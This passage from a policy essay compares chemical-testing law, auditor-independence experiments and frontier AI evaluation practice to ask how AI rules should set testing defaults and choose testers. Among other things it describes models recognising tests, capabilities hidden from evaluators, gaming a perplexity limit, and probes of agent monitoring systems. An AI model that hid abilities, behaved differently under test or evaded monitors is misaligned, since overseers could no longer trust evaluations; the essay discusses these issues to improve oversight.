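The 2016 amendments removed most of this circularity. EPA can now require tests by issuing an order instead of a rule, and it no longer has to find that a chemical may be dangerous before requiring the data it needs to evaluate the risks. It must also reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. Previously, a company could go ahead if EPA didn't object within 90 days.

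EPA's easier power to order tests has not produced large-scale testing. In January 2021 it ordered tests on nine chemicals. In 2022 it began ordering tests on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated compounds, but had covered only a handful of them by the end of 2024. EPA still has to justify each order, choose test methods that spare animals where possible, and deal with companies that would like to share the cost. If a legislature removes the legal obstacle to testing but leaves an agency to order it, the agency's staffing will probably determine how quickly testing happens.

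Industry now complains that EPA demands too much certainty about new chemicals. Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at EPA and now works for a law firm that represents chemical companies, made this complaint to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2026. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026), he said that EPA finds that a new chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk unless its hazards to both health and the environment are low. The finding obliges EPA to restrict the chemical, even if its own review identified no risk, because somebody might one day exceed a safe level. In one of his examples, EPA restricted a biodegradable laundry ingredient even though, by his account, releases at the known processing site would have passed EPA's level of concern only if the site had used seven times the ingredient's entire annual production.

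Most usefully for a drafter, Engler said that companies now avoid the time and expense of tests because a test neither shortens the review nor prevents a restriction unless it shows low hazard. The symptom-checker example gives the same result. With a burden of 10 on untested apps and a penalty for hiding bad results, the company tested and reported, because that cost 14 and not testing cost 16. If the burden stays even after a clean result, testing costs another 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 21, and the company stops testing. For testing to cost less than not testing, a clean result has to lift the burden more than 71 percent of the time. A strict default therefore gets firms to test only if they can expect good results to release them from it.

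Engler supported his case with filing figures. EPA usually received at least 600 new-chemical notices a year before 2016. That fell to 437 in fiscal 2017 and 156 in fiscal 2025. Notices that production had begun dropped from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. But filing fees also rose steeply over the period, and the count doesn't measure how many of the missing chemicals would have been safe. Engler spoke for a coalition his firm had formed to change the law, and he acknowledged that other witnesses blame missing data for delays. The coalition wants Congress to define the difference between "may present" and "not likely to present" a risk, and to stop EPA from counting hypothetical uses.

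The 1976 testing provision and today's reviews of new chemicals both use the word "may", with opposite effects. Under the testing provision, EPA had to establish that an existing chemical "may" be dangerous, so the manufacturer benefited from any doubt. Doubt now works against the manufacturer of a new chemical, because EPA must restrict whatever "may" be dangerous. Someone drafting an AI rule with "may" in its trigger should specify who has to resolve the doubt and what happens if nobody does.

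### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The European Union reversed the default for both existing and new chemicals. Its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH) took effect in June 2007. Before selling a substance, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of it a year must register it with data on its properties and effects. Larger tonnages require more data. No official has to suspect the chemical first, and regulators can demand more tests when they need them to evaluate a risk. Stephenson had long wanted the United States to have a similar power to require test data once production reached a set volume.

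The EU phased in the rule over 11 years, and the European Commission estimated in its 2018 review that registration had cost more than €2 billion. For the most worrying substances, companies also need permission for each use. To get it, they must show either that they can control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

REACH also left gaps. Substances below a tonne a year need no registration, and those just above it need few tests. Companies may also argue from the known effects of a similar chemical instead of testing their own, which saves money and spares animals but can give the wrong answer. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined files on the chemicals made in the largest volumes and reported in 2018 that about a third fell short of the data requirements. Most of those chemicals remained on sale, because a company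 can sell a chemical once it has registered it, and the authorities check only some of the files closely.

Even so, REACH made thousands of companies gather evidence that TSCA had never required. Engler told the senators that some American submitters now launch their products abroad, "even in the European Union under REACH". His remark is anecdotal, but it suggests that firms may prefer a heavy demand for data to a lighter one with an unpredictable outcome.

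### How AI developers word their triggers

A rule triggered by shown harm would leave an untested AI model on sale until somebody else built a case against it, as TSCA did with untested chemicals in 1976. The leading developers' own frameworks use dangerous capabilities as triggers instead, and much depends on the verb they use with the capability.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to have safeguards in place during development for a model that reaches Critical. Read literally, "reach" requires a finding that the model is at that level, so a model that nobody had tested well would be exempt from the safeguards.

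OpenAI has acted on less than that. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg brief, that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security without waiting for a firm answer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing needed for monitoring at about 20 percent, an expense that a less careful developer would save by leaving open whether its model met the threshold.

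When Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. If stricter safeguards apply only once a capability is shown, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. Requiring the developer to rule the capability out removes that advantage, because a weak test can't do so. This depends on an honest judgement about what counts as ruling a capability out, and Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard that judgement can be.

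Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his review of Mythos 5.2, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A judgement that a model falls short of a threshold is only as reliable as the effort put into testing it, and that effort is harder to assess when stronger models recognise tests.

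OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether a trigger has been met. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under TSCA, a government agency had to make the findings and often lacked the information to do so. At AI companies, the people who make the finding have the information, but their employer has to pay for the safeguards if they find that a trigger has been met.

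OpenAI has since added protections that apply without any finding. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, attaches safeguards to three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the first stage. Training runs without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds. These safeguards apply from a model's first day of training, when nobody can yet know what it will be able to do, so they provide a default for untested models that a capability threshold alone doesn't.

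Moving from one stage to the next requires a review, and OpenAI has begun to use safety cases. It wants to use them during training as well as before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses rewards and penalties to teach a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough.

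### Duties that depend on size

Legislatures have mostly based duties on how much computing went into a model rather than on what it can do. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would also have required that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. Developers have adapted their policy documents to such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

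A compute threshold works like REACH's tonnage bands in that the developer knows roughly where it stands before training begins, and records of computer use can confirm it. But while tonnage is a fair guide to how many people and rivers a chemical may reach, compute stands in for capability, and the link between those two has been loosening. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as giving a model more time to reason about each answer.

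By December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, had written that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so some of these models may still cross its threshold. Others probably fall below it, although they are among the most capable in the world. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains covered as a company, but the duties for each new frontier model need not apply to its more efficient ones.

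A legislature can lower the number or let an agency revise it, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly, but it measures the company rather than the model, so it would miss a small firm with a dangerous system.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued for a different sort of threshold, with limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's (2026) summary, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This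 resembles a safety case, except that a measurement of the model determines when the developer has to present it.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. A language model reads a text it has not seen before and, before each token (a word or a piece of one), assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model scores −ln p. The average score over the text is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

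Loss is an attractive measure for a rule that must work even when a firm is reluctant to look for dangers, because developers routinely calculate it during training. Nobody has to commission a study, and the figure is available before release and before anyone knows what dangers the model brings. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer published in reply on 4 December, also calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

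Setting the floor would be difficult. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A floor that allowed a year of progress at the old rate would last about seven weeks at the new one. The data come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact rates may not apply to other text or other companies.

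Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in this one. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, sets them out with his figures. Loss ignores what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. A floor just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that period's progress.

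Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust training so that the number gets worse while the model stays just as able, at almost no cost. If the maker of the model whose perplexity is 4 trained it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, the average score would rise from 1.39 to 1.51 and perplexity from 4 to about 4.5, though the model might write code as well as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

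Auditors would spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could also catch subtler versions by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about changes that might be innocent, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training method that predicts several tokens at once. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. They would welcome the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it.

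Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. The companies could then advance suddenly if the limit were loosened or one of them broke it, and a thief could use the methods immediately.

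Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are much closer to what people fear. But unlike perplexity, they require someone to design tests, run them and try hard to get a high score, and a developer near the limit would prefer a low one. The Altman and Brockman proposal doesn't address this problem. As Constantin notes, it specifies no initial limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a company that breaks the rule.

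### Choosing a default

Waiting until harm is shown works for harms that appear quickly, can be traced to their source and can be remedied. For other harms, the results would probably resemble those of TSCA's first decades. A legislature that still prefers to wait should at least give the regulator the power to order tests without first having evidence of risk, and enough staff to use that power.

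A "cannot rule out" trigger deals with neglect more directly, since the firm gains nothing from a poor test. But nobody can prove that a product is completely free of danger. If the standard is too high, every product stays restricted and firms stop testing, as Engler says chemical companies have done. If the developer sets its own standard, it can lower it when it becomes inconvenient. The rule should therefore specify in advance which results would clear a product, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether the product has achieved them.

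Size thresholds are good for deciding who must produce evidence, though they are too crude to decide which models are dangerous. If developers only have to test and report, a threshold set too low gives some harmless developers extra work, while one set too high lets a dangerous model go unexamined. These are good reasons to set the threshold low and update it often. The case for outright restrictions by size is much weaker, because a mistake could keep a useful product off the market.

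Requiring a safety case before release gives developers the strongest reason to gather evidence. But it favours large companies, and it fails if nobody checks the safety cases, as the REACH files showed. A regulator with few expert readers would do better to require a short set of specified results from every developer and full safety cases from a few.

A limit on perplexity could be used to trigger further testing. A developer whose model fell below the limit would have to run a fuller set of tests, but staying above it would not certify the model as safe. Perplexity's failure to capture gains from reinforcement learning would then matter less, provided that other triggers cover models that improve by other means.

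A law could combine these defaults by using size to decide who must test, requiring the developer to rule out named capabilities before release, and imposing containment of the kind OpenAI now uses until the results are in. OpenAI has said that it wants to work with Congress on mandatory, capability-based national regulation. Such a statute would have to specify how to treat models whose capabilities nobody has measured, including those already in use when it passes. TSCA and REACH both let existing chemicals stay on the market, but TSCA left EPA to review them afterward, while REACH gave their makers deadlines for producing the data.

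## Choosing and paying those who test

A firm that has to test its product before selling it will prefer a lenient tester. If the law made the symptom-checking company commission its hospital study, the company could approach several hospitals and hire the one least likely to report problems. A hospital known for strict work would soon get few of these studies.

How far anyone can trust a test result depends on who picks the tester, who pays, who checks the tester's work and who owns the results. These choices affect one another. Suppose the company picks a hospital to test its product and pays for the study. The hospital makes a profit of $200,000 on each study and expects four more if the company is happy with this one, so honestly reporting harm would cost it $800,000. If an independent team repeats one study in five and always detects slanted results, the penalty for slanting them has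 to exceed $4 million before the hospital is better off reporting honestly. If a regulator assigns hospitals at random, the hospital's next job doesn't depend on what it reports, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order made highly polluting plants submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and sent the report to both the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently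 not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, they chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

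Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. They set the fee at 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, half of them within ten days of the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

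Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, which showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because it was cheaper to make up a number slightly under the limit than to measure a low one.

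The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the colleges. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from accurate audits. When a plant exceeded the limit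 more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the changes came as a package. The sample was too small to test them separately. The bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped then, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though something else may also have changed that year.

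The parts of the package probably depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can take the money without doing better work. Checks do less good if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same results.

In a companion report on the project, Duflo and colleagues gave early results from a parallel experiment that raised government inspections from about two to four a year. The plants inspected more often received more citations but didn't significantly reduce their pollution.

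About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. That gap matters for any rule of this kind. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

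### When the tester wants other work

Like the Gujarat researchers, China's central government stopped the parties being tested from choosing and paying their testers, but it still got distorted readings. Until 2016, Chinese cities ran the stations that measured their own air, and the readings affected their leaders' chances of promotion. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and some in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The environment ministry then hired six private companies through a national tender to run nearly 1,500 stations. It paid all the operating costs and spread each company's stations over several provinces to make it harder for the companies to form close ties with local officials.

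The cities could still buy other things from these companies, such as equipment and services for their own additional stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined 431 such contracts. They tracked every pair of a city and one of the six companies that did business with each other between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, a pair had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company running the city's stations than for the other five. The increase came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 party-state reshuffle and so could still hope for promotion.

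After a city signed a contract with its monitor, the stations reported cleaner air. In slides from May 2026, Fisman and colleagues put the average fall in fine-particle pollution at about 6 percent. Their February paper gives 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure of pollution. Satellite readings of the same areas showed no change.

Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. Still, reported pollution wasn't falling before the contracts, and it fell more in these cities than in others that signed contracts at the same time with a company that didn't run their stations. A closer working relationship also can't explain why the ground readings improved while the satellite readings stayed the same.

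The companies may not have altered any data. The effect was smaller in rainy periods, when spraying water would make less difference, which is consistent with officials spraying the air around the stations and the companies ignoring it. After the contracts, local officials also acted less often against plants within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to plants 30 to 45 kilometres away, which tended to be smaller and less polluting.

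A law that stops a firm from choosing its tester or paying for the test should also bar the firm from giving the tester any other business, during the assignment and for a few years afterwards. Otherwise, in the hospital example, even if a regulator assigned the study at random and paid for it, the company could restore the $800,000 incentive by offering the hospital a software contract. The ban should also cover the parent companies and subsidiaries of both the firm and the tester.

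Fisman and colleagues suggest such a limit but warn that it might have discouraged companies from bidding to run the stations. Where qualified testers are scarce, a legislature could allow some outside business, require both sides to disclose it, and have a second team recheck more of the work of testers who have it. A measurement that neither side controls, like the satellite measurements in China, also helps.

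### Sharing the bill with industry

Public money alone may not pay for enough testing, and industry will want some influence if it contributes. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980 to study the effects of air pollution, offers one solution. The EPA and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding, but neither selects the studies or controls the findings. A committee of scientists chooses the research, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results with the reviewers' comments, whether or not the findings suit its sponsors.

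This arrangement proved useful in a dispute over two large American studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups attacked the findings and wanted the underlying data, which contained confidential medical information. The institute recruited an independent team, which obtained and reanalysed the data and in 2000 largely confirmed the original results. Critics would have found it easier to dismiss the same conclusion from the EPA, and the public would have been less likely to believe a contrary one from carmakers, so both sponsors had reason to value an institute that neither controlled.

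The model has weaknesses as a template for AI. The reanalysis took about three years, and the industry's contributions are voluntary, so companies can threaten to stop paying. A legislature could replace these contributions with a levy on large developers, and a committee independent of both the developers and their regulator would decide how to spend it. Developers would still pay for testing, but none could save money by choosing a cheaper or more accommodating tester.

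### The people who test AI models

By late 2026 several kinds of organisations were testing the most advanced AI models. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ their own experts with public money but have largely relied on developers agreeing to give them access. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell security testing to developers, so they are placed much like Gujarat's auditors under the old system. A small market may make such firms more careful of their reputations, but Duflo and colleagues note that highly concentrated markets in the United States have not reliably kept reporting honest without regulatory oversight.

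METR, the nonprofit whose researchers analysed OpenAI's loss figures, has gone further than most to avoid depending on developers' money. It relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its policy used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns some income from a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

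Donations can evidently support a substantial evaluator. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. But donors can change their priorities, and they are not obliged to pay for the tests a regulator needs most.

Developers also give METR access it can't easily buy elsewhere, including large amounts of free model use and, when they choose, models they haven't released. A company that disliked METR's conclusions couldn't cut the salaries of METR's staff, but it could decline to take part in the next project. The prospect of future access could therefore influence an evaluator, as the prospect of later contracts seems to have influenced China's monitors. There is no sign that this has softened METR's findings. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff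 had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

AI companies sometimes give outside testers impressive access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot study of whether AI agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR could read the models' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers) and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. It then wrote a private report for each company. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* recounts that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published version.

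There are legitimate reasons to let companies approve evidence, since some details could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and this power doesn't let them rewrite METR's conclusions. But it does let them control what evidence readers can use to judge those conclusions. A reader who sees no alarming evidence about a company can't tell whether there was none or whether the company withheld approval.

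Secrecy also makes the evaluator's own work hard to check. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including what it can do, which company made it and when METR is evaluating it, and they refer to it by codename. These precautions are sensible, since METR would lose its access after a leak. But the engineering colleges in Gujarat were able to repeat a fifth of the audits there, and an independent team could hardly do the same with METR's evaluations.

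METR does some checking of this kind on developers. In May 2026 it published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the risks of automating AI research. Reviewing a developer's work costs less than repeating it, but the reviewer starts from the tests the developer chose to run. Anthropic also issues these reports so often that it may be about to publish the next by the time outsiders have examined one.

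### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed requirements for outside evaluation. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

The developer needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer runs the search and appoints the evaluator, so the Code leaves the first of the four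 choices with the party being tested, as Gujarat's old system did. The second exception also gives developers little reason to help increase the supply of evaluators.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts without the developer's agreement, and to demand the access needed for the evaluation. METR helps the Commission's AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, which is useful preparation. But the power will matter only if the Commission uses it often enough for developers to expect it.

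American states require less. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to hire an evaluator, but they have to disclose it if they don't. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, broadly follows California's approach. Disclosure may embarrass a company into commissioning an evaluation, but it doesn't stop the company from choosing a lenient evaluator.

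### Adapting the Gujarat system to AI

A legislature that wanted more than disclosure could combine a levy with random assignment. Evaluators would apply to the regulator to be certified in particular subjects, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the regulator would draw at random from those certified in the relevant subject. An evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so each assignment should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn their clients' books.

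Checking the evaluators would take more thought than it did in Gujarat, where the colleges could take another air sample with the same equipment. A half-hearted test makes an AI model look safer than it is, so a second team should repeat a random share of the tests. The developer must keep a copy of the model so that both teams test exactly the same version. If the second team finds an ability that the first missed, that is the equivalent of a higher pollution reading. The regulator could pay a bonus to evaluators whose results the second team seldom improves on. The bonus must reward accuracy, because paying for the number of dangers found would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

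The evaluator should send its full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer could have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request cuts on stated grounds such as security or trade secrets. The regulator would decide on the requests, and the published version would include a note on how much was cut and whether the cuts affected the conclusions. If the developer could delay publication indefinitely, it could keep unfavorable results from the public without having to influence the evaluator.

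Outside researchers would still be necessary under these measures. An assigned evaluator tests for the dangers the regulator has thought of, while outside researchers may notice something nobody asked about, provided they can investigate without being sued.

### How long a strong study takes

Even a well-paid and independent tester needs time, and AI models may change before the results are ready. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public example, a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, run at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It tested whether beginners could do the work by hand, instead of using the usual written questions.

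The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

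Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

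So this was good evidence against a very large effect in that setting, but it didn't rule out a moderate one. The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. By the standard formula, if the true success rate is 6.6 percent, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling, more than four times as many as they had.

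OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running, and participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended on 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues published their findings in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By December, the models that participants had used for most of the trial were about a year and a half old, and several generations had replaced them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the findings as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

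If a rule required a trial like this before restricting each model, the restriction would almost always come too late. Such trials are mainly useful for calibrating faster tests. If regulators know how beginners performed in a laboratory using models with certain scores on written questions, they can better judge what a new model's scores mean. They would need to repeat the trials at regular intervals, and could save months by paying for a standing laboratory with trained staff, an approved protocol and a pool of volunteers. The rule would still need a default for models released in the meantime.

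The trial also shows how funders can be involved in decisions about publication. An advisory board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, each had one representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, although the researchers consulted them on parts of the design.

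Nothing suggests that the funders interfered, and a review before publication is reasonable when a study might help someone make a weapon. The researchers had also publicly registered their main measure of success in advance, so anyone could have noticed a switch to a more convenient one. But the result was fairly comfortable for the industry, so we can't tell from it how the board would have handled an alarming one. A safer arrangement would keep funders off the board and let it remove dangerous details but not withhold the main finding.

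### Who brings evidence to the regulators

Independent findings make little difference if they never reach the officials who write the rules. In the United States, federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules and must consider the comments. Critics fear that AI companies use their technical knowledge to dominate this process. Wagner, who explained why manufacturers choose ignorance, also described how well-resourced firms gain an advantage by flooding agencies with technical information.

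In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

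Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, and businesses were no more likely to do so than the others. Thirty-eight commenters (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55 percent of these self-citations. But 64 percent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with about 39 percent for universities. An agency that wants independent evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whatever kind of organisation submitted it.

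Tran and colleagues see a conflict between how little evidence businesses cite and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The figures only partly support that criticism, because a citation may be irrelevant or misleading, and the researchers left out reports attached to comments. They also couldn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a rule. Companies can influence officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress, so they may have more influence than their public comments suggest.

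The findings suggest that agencies can't count on businesses to volunteer much evidence when invited to comment. Regulators often most need an AI developer's unpublished test results, and the invitation doesn't oblige the developer to hand them over.

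## Watching for harm after release

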